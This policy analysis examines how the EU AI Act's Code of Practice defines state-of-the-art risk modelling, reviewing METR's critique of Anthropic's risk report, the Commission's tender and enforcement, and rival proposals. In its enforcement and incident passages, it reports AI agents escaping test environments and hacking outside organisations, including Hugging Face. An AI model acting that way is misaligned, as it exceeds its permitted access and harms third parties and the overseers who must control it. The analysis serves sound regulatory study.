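The evidence for the first step came mainly from a survey of 16 employees, because Anthropic's models already did too well on most of its autonomy tests for the results to be informative. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Five employees initially chose something other than the lowest option. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported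 that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

That was not quite accurate, because one of the five had never directly answered the question, as Anthropic told METR during the review. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, so in May it published two versions of its review (METR, 2026), one assessing the original report and one taking the expected changes into account.

More seriously, the lowest option on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen this option, and Anthropic could have reported the same result. A 40% chance of a model that can replace researchers is hard to reconcile with a "very low" risk unless the later steps to catastrophe are very unlikely, and the argument doesn't cover those steps. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write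 any percentage.

METR also thought the survey might have nudged people towards reassuring answers. The introduction to the form said that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher risk level in or out, and the key table listed capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic followed up selectively with people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw only summaries of those conversations, but had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. Because of its earlier experiments with software developers, METR was also sceptical that employees can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work.

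The later steps also have gaps. METR thought AI research is probably an early proxy for other fields, but wanted Anthropic to support this with evidence. It also pointed out that a model needn't fully automate research to be dangerous. If AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously. The survey asked about replacing a whole researcher, so it could miss this kind of speed-up.

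The public can't check much of this, because the survey questions, the follow-up conversations, Anthropic's internal tests and its monitoring for signs of faster progress are unpublished. METR also recommended that Anthropic better describe what access participants had to the model and for how long. METR saw part of the material under a confidentiality agreement that let Anthropic veto publication of the review. Anthropic could have used this veto to block criticism, though it made no redactions, and METR wants to limit such vetoes in future.

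METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Without this outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. This matters because Measure 3.3 concerns the method. A company using a weak method can reach the right answer by luck, and its next assessment may concern a model for which no outside evidence exists yet.

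By August, Anthropic also had a finer measure, a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers. According to Mowshowitz, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Such scores can reveal a trend that a yes-or-no question would hide. But someone still has to explain what a score of 62.8% implies for the chance of a catastrophe.

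### What outside comparisons measure

For *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages that matched the third draft of the Code. They found relevant quotations from at least five companies for most measures on safety and security, so much of the draft had some precedent in the industry. They did not present these matches as a finding about legal compliance.

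It is weak evidence about risk modelling in particular, which was still optional in the third draft. A quotation also shows only that a company wrote about a subject, not that it did the work well or considers its method the best. Some matches are unsurprising because the Code drew on industry practice. When Anthropic announced that it would sign the Code, it described the Code's Frameworks as building on Anthropic's own policy.

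METR's sample Framework of August 2025 shows what a company might write if it took the Code as its starting point. METR describes the danger at each risk tier and, where it can, provides a test. An AI model reaches the cyber tier if it has a 50% chance of solving problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR explains that such a model could make attacks cheaper and more frequent, but it doesn't derive the eight-hour and 50% figures from a pathway. METR warns that the Code does not prescribe these tiers and that the safeguards it lists may not be sufficient.

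For biological weapons, METR's sample relies on decisions companies have already made. The developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think each took precautions because their models might have reached a dangerous level. METR presumes that any model with similar test scores is in the same tier, unless new evidence, such as a laboratory experiment, suggests otherwise. This gives companies a definite test to apply, but if those three developers were wrong, any company that followed the sample would repeat their mistake.

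The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index compares companies more directly. For its November 2025 edition, the institute examined eight companies against the Code's measures, but it found published safety frameworks for only five: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. One table, in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), covers how companies find and classify risks. Another covers governance and shows, for example, that Meta's and xAI's frameworks mentioned no internal or external audit. This is useful to know, but a company with excellent auditors can still have a poor risk model. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since replaced the versions of their frameworks that the institute used.

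A 2026 commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the new version an improvement but criticises it for still relying on internal judgement with "limited external accountability". The criticism also partly applies to the other companies. Anthropic's policy lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, request an external review of a Risk Report. The trust had not requested one for the August report, and Mowshowitz urged it to do so next time.

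According to their documents, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both use threat modelling to set capability levels, test their AI models against those levels, and leave the final decision to judgement. This approach counts as best practice if providers accept it as the best method, but they sound unsure. Google DeepMind expects its Framework to "evolve substantially". OpenAI calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory. Anthropic has written that ruling out one dangerous capability required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A provider could fairly reply that the best available method can still be unsatisfactory. But that would make this approach best practice at most, and Measure 3.3 requires more than providers' acceptance.

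### Why companies use words and withhold details

Companies say they rely on qualitative judgement mainly because the evidence is weak. Google DeepMind says its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. In 2024, Anthropic's policy required tests that would give warning well before a model became dangerous. The company admitted that its techniques could not support confident predictions of this kind and that it had used rough ones instead. It added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. OpenAI says it relies on qualitative judgement about nuclear weapons because nobody can fully study their development without classified information.

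Weak evidence is a good reason not to publish a single precise figure, but companies can still publish a wide range to express their uncertainty. METR's advice on the survey shows that the first improvement could be modest, since a box marked "<1%" needs no new data. Companies that keep verbal ratings could attach numerical ranges to them, which would let outsiders compare the ratings over time and between companies.

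Anthropic says it redacts parts of its risk reports to prevent misuse and to protect commercially sensitive information. The misuse concern is strongest for biological weapons, because a good risk model identifies the step at which attackers most need help, and publishing it would show them where to concentrate. Misuse is hardly a reason to redact the wording of a staff survey. Commercial sensitivity may explain more there, because competitors would be interested in a company's internal measures of how fast its research is going.

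Confidential review partly addresses both concerns. METR could report that the survey's options were too coarse without revealing anything dangerous, and the AI Office can see more than METR did. But a reviewer can examine only what the company provides, and the public has to trust the reviewer.

The incidents of 2026 show how much an omitted detail can change a risk estimate. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its models had hacked real websites, or about 1 in 47,000 runs. Risk modellers usually lack rates like this, but this one depends on which runs are counted. If only 1,000 of them gave a model any chance to reach the internet, the relevant rate would be 3 in 1,000. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, published a letter complaining that Anthropic had not fully answered which period, models and types of evaluation the runs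 covered, or whether these were the only incidents. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's risk model assumes monitoring would catch serious misbehaviour, yet the company found these incidents only when it looked back after similar events at OpenAI.

Some of the most useful information is also the most embarrassing to publish. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had been off for eleven months in chats with contractors. The Next Web considered this the most serious disclosure in the report. A company that published only a one-word rating would have avoided the bad press, so openness can put a company at a disadvantage to less open competitors.

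The disclosure also lets other risk modellers correct a company's assumptions. Suppose a company assumes that its filters block 95% of dangerous requests and let 5% through. If the filters are off for a tenth of all requests, the share that gets through is really 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100%, or 14.5%, nearly three times as high. Tests of the filters would not reveal the difference.

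## What the European Commission has done to settle the standard

The Commission does not appear to have said publicly which risk-modelling methods are state of the art. But it has hired outside groups to build risk models for the AI Office, and it is questioning two companies whose AI agents hacked other organisations.

### A €9 million tender

In May 2025 the Commission opened a €9 million tender for technical help with assessing systemic risks, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). The Commission's tender notice, titled *Artificial Intelligence Act*, divides the work into six lots. Four match the Code's mandatory risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyber-attacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. A fifth covers "sociotechnical" risks, roughly those that depend on how society uses AI. Lot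 6 funds software, cloud infrastructure and methods for testing AI agents, regardless of the risk being assessed.

The five risk lots share a list of tasks, though their scope varies. The contractors hold several workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, risk scenarios and matching thresholds. They then develop evaluation tools, fit existing public tests into the same structure, and write a reference procedure and a reporting template for assessing risk with those tests. The AI Office can also order extra work, such as studies of uplift, and receives regular briefings on new AI models and incidents.

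The order of these tasks matters because a company that starts from a test it already has may end up with a threshold that nobody can connect to harm. In the invented hospital case, a workshop would first work out which step holds criminal gangs back, then decide how much help with that step would be too much, and only then commission a test.

The reference procedure could become the closest thing to an official method. It would have no legal force of its own, but the AI Office might question a company more closely about its reasons under Measure 10.1 if the company used a different method.

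At least two lead contractors have announced their roles. The non-profit FAR.AI leads the CBRN lot, according to its *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which developed the scenario-based method described earlier. GovAI is a subcontractor for threat modelling, alongside Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot, where it will try to make AI models misbehave. The consultancy Technopolis Group won the work on sociotechnical risks. Its collaborators include the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. These announcements do not name the lead contractors for cyber-attacks, loss of control, manipulation or the testing software.

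Both announcements describe plans. No contractor appears to have published a risk model, threshold or reference procedure from the tender yet, though the AI Office may have drafts. SecureBio (2026) gives the most detail on what it will deliver. It will add existing tests, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, to the Commission's collection, build new ones for threats that current tests miss, and measure how human experts perform for comparison. The new tests probably matter more, because AI models already match top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, so a high score no longer distinguishes a new model from its predecessors.

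The budget is modest for this much work. The six lots average €1.5 million each, or about €500,000 a year over three years, although the Commission may not have divided the money equally. That could pay for workshops and expert panels, but large laboratory experiments on uplift would use it up quickly. Only early results can inform the first two-yearly review of the Code, due around the middle of 2027, because the CBRN contract lasts three years from early 2026 and the sociotechnical one runs to the end of 2028.

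### Tests that companies cannot see

The new evaluation tools will be "private to the Commission". This makes sense because a company that knew the questions could train its AI model on them, deliberately or by accident, which would make its scores unreliable. But without seeing the tests, companies may not know what standard they have to meet.

Suppose the company in the running example reports its score of 40 out of 100 against a threshold of 60, and the AI Office then runs a private test on which the same model scores 70. The AI Office's testers may have given the model better tools or more attempts, or their practice networks may have been easier to break into. They may also have tested a different skill because the AI Office has a different view of how gangs attack hospitals. The company cannot respond sensibly until it knows which of these explains the gap.

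The AI Office could keep the test questions secret and still publish the pathways, the thresholds and the conditions of the tests. The tender notice makes only the evaluation tools private and leaves open whether anyone outside the Commission will see the risk models. The case for keeping the risk models secret is stronger for biological weapons than for manipulation or sociotechnical risks.

A Commission regulation in force since 10 August 2026, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, gives some protection to a company facing a fine. It covers the company's access to the file, its written observations on preliminary findings, and the protection of confidential information. The company could use these rights to contest a private test, but only long after it had chosen its method.

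### Method developers among the contractors

Some people who propose risk-modelling methods are also helping to decide what counts as a good one. Malcolm Murray, first author of SaferAI's method, also co-wrote two papers that use the broader definition of risk modelling, which covers that method. SaferAI now helps build the Commission's CBRN risk models. If the workshops adopted its method as the reference procedure, SaferAI would have contributed to the method, the definition and the choice. Technopolis helped the AI Office prepare the Code and will design a "technical compliance toolkit". None of this is evidence that anyone has acted improperly.

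Some overlap is probably unavoidable in a field this small. If the Commission excluded everyone who had developed a method, it would have to rely more on AI companies' staff, who have a larger stake in the result, or on consultants who would need to learn the subject first. The Commission lost the electron microscope case partly because it relied on inexpert advice, so using such consultants would also carry a legal risk.

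Safeguards are justified even if everyone acts in good faith, because people who have spent years on a method may overrate it, and the evidence is not yet good enough to show them they are wrong. The choice of method therefore depends heavily on judgement, and the interests of those who judge matter more than they would in a field with better data.

The recitals of the regulation that set up the AI Act's Scientific Panel, a separate group of expert advisers, already call for public declarations of interest, a public list of members and transparent working. The short description in the tender notice mentions no similar measures for contractors, although EU procurement rules deal with conflicts of interest in general. The Commission can hardly do without these contractors, so it has all the more reason to disclose their interests and have someone else check their preferred methods. Workshop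 participants could, for instance, apply two rival methods to the same attack and record why they preferred one.

### Meetings with the signatories

The AI Office chairs the Signatory Taskforce, a forum for the Code's signatories. Its purpose, according to the European Commission, is "a coherent application of the Code". It met on 30 January, 27 March and 17 July 2026. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* summarises the July meeting and mentions no discussion of which risk-modelling methods qualify. However, two of the meeting's topics are relevant to how a company builds a risk model.

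One was how companies can analyse the use of their AI models after release. The AI Office explained that this information can complement pre-release tests and contribute to risk assessment. In the hospital case, usage records could show how many people ask for help with ransomware and how often they try. Both are factors in the calculation of yearly harm, and no benchmark measures them.

The other topic was "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company go ahead with a more capable AI model because competitors have deployed potentially unsafe ones. The effect of such a clause depends on the baseline in the company's risk model. In the earlier worked example, attacks on hospitals cost €10 million a year without AI and €34.6 million with it. If rivals' models alone had already raised the cost to €30 million, the company's new model would add €4.6 million to the present level, but the total would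 be €24.6 million higher than without AI. With a limit of €20 million of added harm, the company could release the model under the first baseline but not under the second.

Measure 3.3 does not specify a baseline. The AI Office has given a little guidance on method, but only in a meeting, where it told signatories that they should reserve marginal-risk clauses for exceptional circumstances and use them with appropriate safeguards. This suggests it would not accept the lower figure as a routine justification.

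### Sixty outside experts

On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed the Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, according to its announcement *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The experts serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms, and the Commission says most work in academia. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair.

The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about an AI model if a simple majority of its members agree. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that an alert allows the Commission to demand documents, test the model or request measures, and can lead the Commission to classify the model as carrying systemic risk. The panel can also start a request for information if a third of its members agree, or 20 people if all 60 seats are filled.

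None of these powers lets the panel rule that a method is state of the art. Article 68 of the AI Act asks it to contribute to tools and methods for evaluating what AI models can do, but doesn't mention risk modelling. But Eder and colleagues argue that the wider community of experts establishes the state of the art. If they are right, an independent panel of 60 is an obvious source of that community's opinion for the AI Office.

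So far, events have shaped much of the panel's agenda. The Commission convened a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which people lost control of AI models. The panel also discussed whether people can still monitor what AI models are doing, and the prospect of AI that improves itself. It met in person for the first time on 23 November, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

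### Guidance, standards and the review of the Code

When the Commission published the Code, the chairs and vice-chairs who had drafted its safety chapter listed what else the regime would need, in a statement that appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They wanted the AI Office to keep giving guidance on how to comply as the technology changed, and several of their other requests affect whether it could do so.

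| What the chairs asked for | What has happened |
|---|---|
| A review about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases | The AI Office plans a review at least every two years and may propose a streamlined process |
| Continuing guidance on how to comply | The AI Office says it may clarify concepts in the Code |
| A safety unit of 100 people, within a team of 200 for the whole Act | Pisonero Hernández reported 40 people working on AI safety, out of 140 in the AI Office, before August 2026 |
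| A unit that follows developments at the frontier of AI | Contractors under the tender brief the AI Office on new AI models and incidents |
| More international engagement | The EU backs a proposal for an international body to monitor AI safety |

Guidance could do more to settle the standard than anything else on this list, because recital (i) requires signatories to read the safety chapter in accordance with it. If the AI Office wrote that risk models for cyber-attacks should estimate the chance of success at each step, a signatory that used only a ratings table would struggle to argue that it had complied. The guidelines of July 2025 mainly explain which companies and AI models the rules cover. The European Commission says the AI Office may issue more guidance "to further clarify concepts relevant for the code", and "state of the art" seems an obvious concept to include.

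One good reason to delay guidance is that the methods are changing quickly, and early guidance could fix the field on one of them before anyone has compared it properly with the others. A shortage of staff may be another. The safety staff who have to judge companies' reasons for choosing a method also handle incidents, tests and requests for information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October 2026 the Commission faced criticism at home over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Contractors can do some of the technical work, but officials still have to decide what the law requires.

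Standards bodies have not filled the gap either. In 2023 the Commission asked the European bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The request did not cover the Article 55 duties for general-purpose models, which were not yet law.

Recital (d) of the Code says that signatories may be able to rely on international standards to the extent that they cover the Code's provisions. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on AI risk management, but neither specifies a method for modelling catastrophic misuse. IEC 31010, a general standard on risk assessment, describes many techniques, including fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks. A company could cite it to show that its tool is well established, but this would be weak evidence that the tool is at the forefront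 of AI risk modelling and would not show that the company used it well.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The AI Office called each letter a "Simple request for information", though Mätzler warns that the requests were less simple than the title suggests. In an October speech quoted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that the requests addressed issues such as security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use AI models. As far as the Commission's public statements go, the requests did not concern risk modelling. Virkkunen did not mention it, though a question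 about monitoring could easily lead to one about risk models.

The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic over this summer's incidents come closer to Measure 3.3. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's account of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

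In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026) relays that report in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, along with the Commission's answer that it had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission hasn't confirmed that risk assessment is at issue or accused either company of using an outdated method.

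The companies have a serious legal argument, accepted by some lawyers, that the incidents are beyond the Commission's reach. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on an AI model before it reaches the market. But the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that a test which breaks into real organisations is no longer confined to a laboratory. The companies could answer that they never meant to test in the real world. They would also struggle to rely on the exclusion for any AI model that was already on sale when the test took place.

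The Code supports a broader view of what companies must assess. Both companies have signed it, and its recital (a) says that providers should assess risk throughout the life of an AI model, including development before release. However, the Code is a voluntary way of complying with the Act, so it can hardly extend the Commission's power to impose fines beyond what the Act allows.

If the Commission does open proceedings, it could ask whether either company's risk model for loss of control included an agent escaping during a test, and it may not need to compare risk-modelling methods. It could criticise a company for omitting that pathway whatever method the company had used. If a company had included it, the Commission could ask what probability the company gave it and which safeguards followed. Other companies would learn from such a decision that they should include their own testing in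 their risk models, but they would still have to work out for themselves whether a ratings table is good enough.

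## Proposals for a workable definition

Researchers have proposed several ways to decide which risk-modelling methods meet the standard. The most developed proposal is a 17-author memo by Eder and colleagues, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in April 2026. Most of the alternatives come from general work on AI risk management rather than from attempts to define "state of the art".

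### A process run by the AI Office

Eder and colleagues treat the state of the art as the outcome of a process. A method qualifies when experts outside the AI companies have tested the claims about it, for example through peer review, independent reproduction or expert elicitation. Anyone can propose a method, including a provider, a university or a campaign group.

In the invented hospital case, the university's simulation of criminal gangs would go through three steps:

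1. Monitoring: the AI Office looks for gaps in current practice. It notices, say, that companies' ratings tables gave the same answer before and after AI models learned to find software flaws.
2. Innovation and evidence sharing: the university sends the AI Office its simulation and the supporting data through a secure channel, and another group reruns it.
3. Assessment and communication: the AI Office decides whether the simulation meets three criteria, with help from the Scientific Panel where necessary, and tells companies the result.

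The AI Office would also keep a register of state-of-the-art measures and restrict access to sensitive details. The Signatory Taskforce can already share this information with providers, but a register would also inform researchers and civil society.

The first criterion is availability, which means that providers must be able to adopt the method in practice. EU law on industrial emissions has a similar requirement for its best available techniques. The simulation would not meet this criterion if it relied on police files that no company may see. A method can still be available if its developer discloses only part of it because full disclosure would create a security risk or make the method less effective.

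Proportionality is harder to apply. Eder and colleagues want a measure to sit at the "optimal frontier of effectiveness and burden", an idea that Mougan and colleagues also use for model evaluations. A method is on the frontier if no other method does at least as well for less. Suppose that the AI Office measures effectiveness by the share of past attack routes that each method would have found (all figures invented):

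| Method | Cost | Past attack routes found |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings table | €20,000 | 40% |
| Pathway calculation | €300,000 | 70% |
| Consultants' report | €500,000 | 60% |
| Simulation | €3 million | 75% |

The consultants' report is not on the frontier, because the pathway calculation finds more and costs less. The other three methods are on it, including the ratings table, because no cheaper method does as well. The frontier alone therefore rules out only one of the four methods.

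Mougan and colleagues avoid this result for evaluations by requiring a minimum level of effectiveness. They judge effectiveness by whether an evaluation is realistic, sensitive to changes in the AI model, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous. The sensitivity criterion would also work well for risk modelling. For example, a ratings table would fail it if the rating was still "moderate" after the AI model's success rate had doubled.

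Someone must then decide whether finding another 5% of attack routes is worth €2.7 million. Eder and colleagues say that the precautionary principle, which allows regulators to act before the evidence is complete, justifies more demanding measures where risks are uncertain or elevated. Most systemic risks are uncertain, so the principle could justify the simulation almost every time unless the AI Office explained how much expense a given level of uncertainty warrants.

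The remaining criterion is verifiability. People other than providers must be able to examine the claims about a method, which requires clear documentation and, where the method involves empirical tests, reproducible results. This is feasible for cyber-attacks but much harder for loss of control. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of testing AI models from the outside, argues that nobody can confirm from a model's behaviour and documentation alone that it has no hidden objectives. It rates 21 laws and governance schemes by whether current methods can verify the claims they require, and puts Article 55 of the AI Act in the worst group. Most of the ratings rely on secondary sources, but the Article 55 rating is based on the Act itself. Singapore's AI Verify toolkit does better because its claims are narrower, such as how a system handles specified inputs, and third parties can rerun the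 tests.

A company can document its method fully and still reach a conclusion that nobody can check. If the AI Office required conclusions to be verifiable, probably no method for modelling loss-of-control risk would qualify, but if it required only the method to be verifiable, a carefully documented guess might qualify.

The proposal also does not settle how to make the central comparison. Eder and colleagues recommend that the AI Office issue guidance on how to evaluate a measure's effectiveness, but nobody yet knows how to do that for risk models. They want the Scientific Panel to have a formal role in giving opinions on contested or high-impact claims, and they want the AI Office to regularly collect views from leading researchers, government AI safety institutes and its own Network of Evaluators. These steps would lead to better-informed judgements, but the evidence would still be incomplete.

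A company might object that the AI Office has no power to declare a method state of the art, since the drafters dropped its guidance from the final definition. The AI Office could reply that its guidance still has weight under recital (i). That reply seems good enough if the AI Office gives reasons in its register and allows companies to show that another method is as good. It would be weaker if the AI Office claimed that the register was exhaustive.

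The Code already gives the AI Office a more modest option. Under Measure 3.3, companies must take into account the information they gathered while identifying risks. Under Measure 2.1, this includes relevant information that the AI Office or the Scientific Panel sends them or publishes. The AI Office could therefore send the simulation's findings to every signatory without needing a register. Companies would have to consider the findings but would not have to adopt the method.

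### Minimum content for every risk model

The AI Office could instead specify what every risk model must contain and let developers choose the method. Touzet and colleagues describe an arrangement in which developers must build scenarios and account for dependence between events, and independent experts audit the result. They also want developers to report uncertainty explicitly. Jackson and colleagues would add a record of the assumptions behind each figure, the evidence for them and the level of confidence.

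An official could check much of this without knowing which method is best. For the hospital attacks, the company would have to show the pathways it modelled and state its assumptions, for example that backups stop half of all attacks. It would also have to give a range for the yearly harm, explain which steps tend to succeed or fail together, and attach an outside reviewer's report. The Code already has comparable rules for model evaluations, so these requirements would fit its structure.

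A company could meet all these minimum content requirements with a poor method. For example, a ratings table with clear assumptions, wide ranges and a reviewer's report would pass. Meeting the requirements therefore does not show that the company's modelling is at the forefront, which is how the Code defines state of the art.

The minimum standard may currently be fairly close to the state of the art. Touzet and colleagues found that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between risk factors. Even SaferAI's method, one of the leading ones, treats some factors as independent that probably are not, so a rule that required companies to model every dependence could exclude it. A more sensible rule would require companies to list the factors they treat as independent and explain why.

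Outside review is useful only if the reviewer is willing to disagree. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that no organisation should provide services to a developer and later audit it. Some suggested that companies should build the basic risk models and outside evaluators should use their own information to challenge or extend them. Jackson and colleagues also want research on randomly assigning evaluators to companies, which would prevent a company from choosing a lenient one.

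### A detailed technical standard

In *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* (Tech Policy Press), UC Berkeley researchers called for mandatory safety standards, including criteria for unacceptable risk, and for regulators with enough authority and resources to enforce them. Such a standard could build on the practices that Barrett (2025) and seven co-authors have published for identifying, analysing and mitigating the risks of general-purpose models. These practices are mainly for the developers of the largest models.

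*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) makes a related case for a "gold standard" for sorting AI systems by expected harm. It accepts that companies' different approaches have encouraged experiments, but argues that they make it hard to compare companies or to work out the total risk that society is accepting. It also concedes that the science is too immature to establish which approaches are best.

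Many industries already model risk under common standards. According to Touzet and colleagues, banks follow the Basel Committee's standards, airlines follow the International Civil Aviation Organization's, and nuclear operators follow the International Atomic Energy Agency's. AI companies could begin by standardising the parts that risk models share, such as lists of attackers' steps. Jackson and colleagues consider the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue a good starting point for cyber-attacks, but they know of no equivalent for the Code's other three mandatory risks.

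A standard may also fail to clarify what "state of the art" means. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) calls the phrase vague "to the point of being circular", because it is unclear whether standards must follow the state of the art or determine it. If they determine it, then whatever a committee adopts is state of the art by definition, and a company that follows the standard cannot fall behind until the committee revises it.

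When the Commission drafted its request for AI standards, it wrote that the state of the art does not necessarily include the latest research if that research is still experimental. This is reasonable for software that screens job applicants, where tested alternatives exist. If a standard for Measure 3.3 took the same approach, companies could ignore most published risk-modelling methods, because nearly all of them are experimental.

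### A limit on risk

Under another approach, the regulator sets a maximum level of risk and lets developers decide how to show they are below it. Touzet and colleagues present this as one possible framework, based on earlier work by Campos and colleagues. The developer estimates the probability of the harm and its size, for example in money or lives. The regulator compares the estimate with the limit it set in advance and decides whether the developer may release the AI model.

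Caputo and colleagues want numerical risk estimates wherever analysts can produce them, and think cyber-attacks are a good place to start. Where the estimates would have unacceptably large margins of error, they would use scenarios, and capability levels only if scenarios are not feasible either. They call the choice of an acceptable level of risk an important political question, which AI companies currently answer themselves.

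A limit makes the dispute about methods more important, though it may seem to make it unnecessary. In the hard case of the two rivals, where the estimates were 2% and 10%, a limit of 5% would let the company release its AI model under one method but not the other. A company free to choose its method would have good reason to prefer the one that gave the lower figure. The regulator could insist on the higher of the two estimates, but then the company would no longer be free to choose.

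The regulator would also have to choose what to measure. Suppose one AI model adds €10 million of harm every year, while another adds nothing in most years but has a 1% yearly chance of causing €1 billion of harm. Both average €10 million, so both would pass a limit of €20 million on average harm. Banks face a similar problem, and Touzet and colleagues describe two of the measures they use. Value-at-risk is the loss that a bank has a given chance, such as 95%, of not exceeding. On this measure, the first AI model scores €10 million and the second scores zero, because its disaster falls within the 5% of cases that the measure leaves out. Conditional value-at-risk is the average loss in the worst cases. Over the worst 1% of years, it is €10 million for the first model and €1 billion for the second. A limit on systemic risk should use something closer to conditional value-at-risk, but analysts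 find rare disasters the hardest to estimate.

Limiting each company's risk does not limit the total risk. If ten companies each had a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster, independently of one another, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6% a year. The regulator would have to set a total first and then divide it among the companies, and each new company would reduce the others' shares.

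For the most severe harms, Touzet and colleagues argue that the probability must be zero. They compare this with the rule that an airliner must be able to climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off. Aircraft makers can demonstrate this, but AI developers cannot yet offer such guarantees, so Touzet and colleagues want more research into provably safe AI models. Until that research succeeds, a limit of zero would effectively ban any AI model that might cause such a harm.

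### Leaving the term open

The Commission could also leave the phrase as it is and let enforcement clarify its meaning. Few people seem to defend this as a permanent solution. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs and vice-chairs who left the phrase open also asked the AI Office to keep issuing guidance. The industry paper on the third draft comes closer to defending it, with its case for optional criteria.

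Still, the case for waiting is reasonable. Officials will learn which questions matter by deciding real disputes, and a definition written now might settle the wrong ones. They can act against a plainly inadequate method even while the term is left open, because recital (i) calls for interpreting the Code in light of its purpose. Mougan and colleagues also expect regulators to decide case by case how far an evaluation must meet their criteria.

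There will probably be few cases, however, because only a handful of companies are covered and the Commission can resolve many disputes about safety without ruling on a risk-modelling method. Even at one such ruling a year, the five hard cases would take five years to settle. In the meantime, a cautious company might pay for more than the law requires, while a less careful one might count on nobody asking.

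### The five hard cases

The table applies the other four proposals to the five hard cases. An open term answers none of them in advance.

| Case | Process and register | Minimum content | Technical standard | Risk limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret in-house method | Counts after confidential review | Counts if an outside reviewer can examine it | Counts only if the standard accepts equivalents | Counts |
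| New paper that nobody has reproduced | Does not count yet | Counts if the content is complete, even if the results are wrong | Does not count before the next revision | Counts |
| Method that every provider uses | Counts if outside experts have validated it | Counts if the content is complete | Counts if the standard includes it | Counts |
| Two rivals with no ranking | Both may count, and the panel can give an opinion | Both count | The committee lists both or picks one | No answer, so the company can use the lower figure |
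| Small provider that cannot afford the leading method | Cost matters, but it is unclear whether the provider's size does | No exception, though a cheap method may pass | No exception unless the standard contains one | Any method it can afford, if the estimate is credible |

The risk limit gives the clearest answers because it does not assess methods. A company could therefore satisfy it with a simulation that no one had reproduced, if it happened to give a low figure. A limit needs another rule to exclude bad estimates, and a minimum-content requirement is an obvious candidate. Touzet and colleagues combine the two in their example.

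The process is most convincing in the case of the unreproduced paper. A company would not have to switch methods because of one new result, but it could see what evidence the simulation still lacked, and the university would know what to supply. The process also handles a method that every provider uses sensibly, because it distinguishes a good method from a merely cheap one without counting how many providers use it.

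None of the proposals resolves the case of the two rivals. A workable rule would require companies to use both methods for the most serious risks and to explain any large difference between the results. A company that got 2% from one method and 10% from the other would have to find the assumption responsible, and nobody would have to rank the methods. But the rule would make the small provider's problem worse, because that provider would have to pay for two methods when it could barely afford one.

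### Incentives, secrecy and staff

A company that invents a better risk-modelling method may raise its own legal burden. Once the method is on a register, the company has to keep using it or something as good, and the new method may reveal risks the old one missed. Jan and Charbel observe that companies already lack strong incentives to produce more or better risk models. A rule that added to the inventor's burden would weaken those incentives further.

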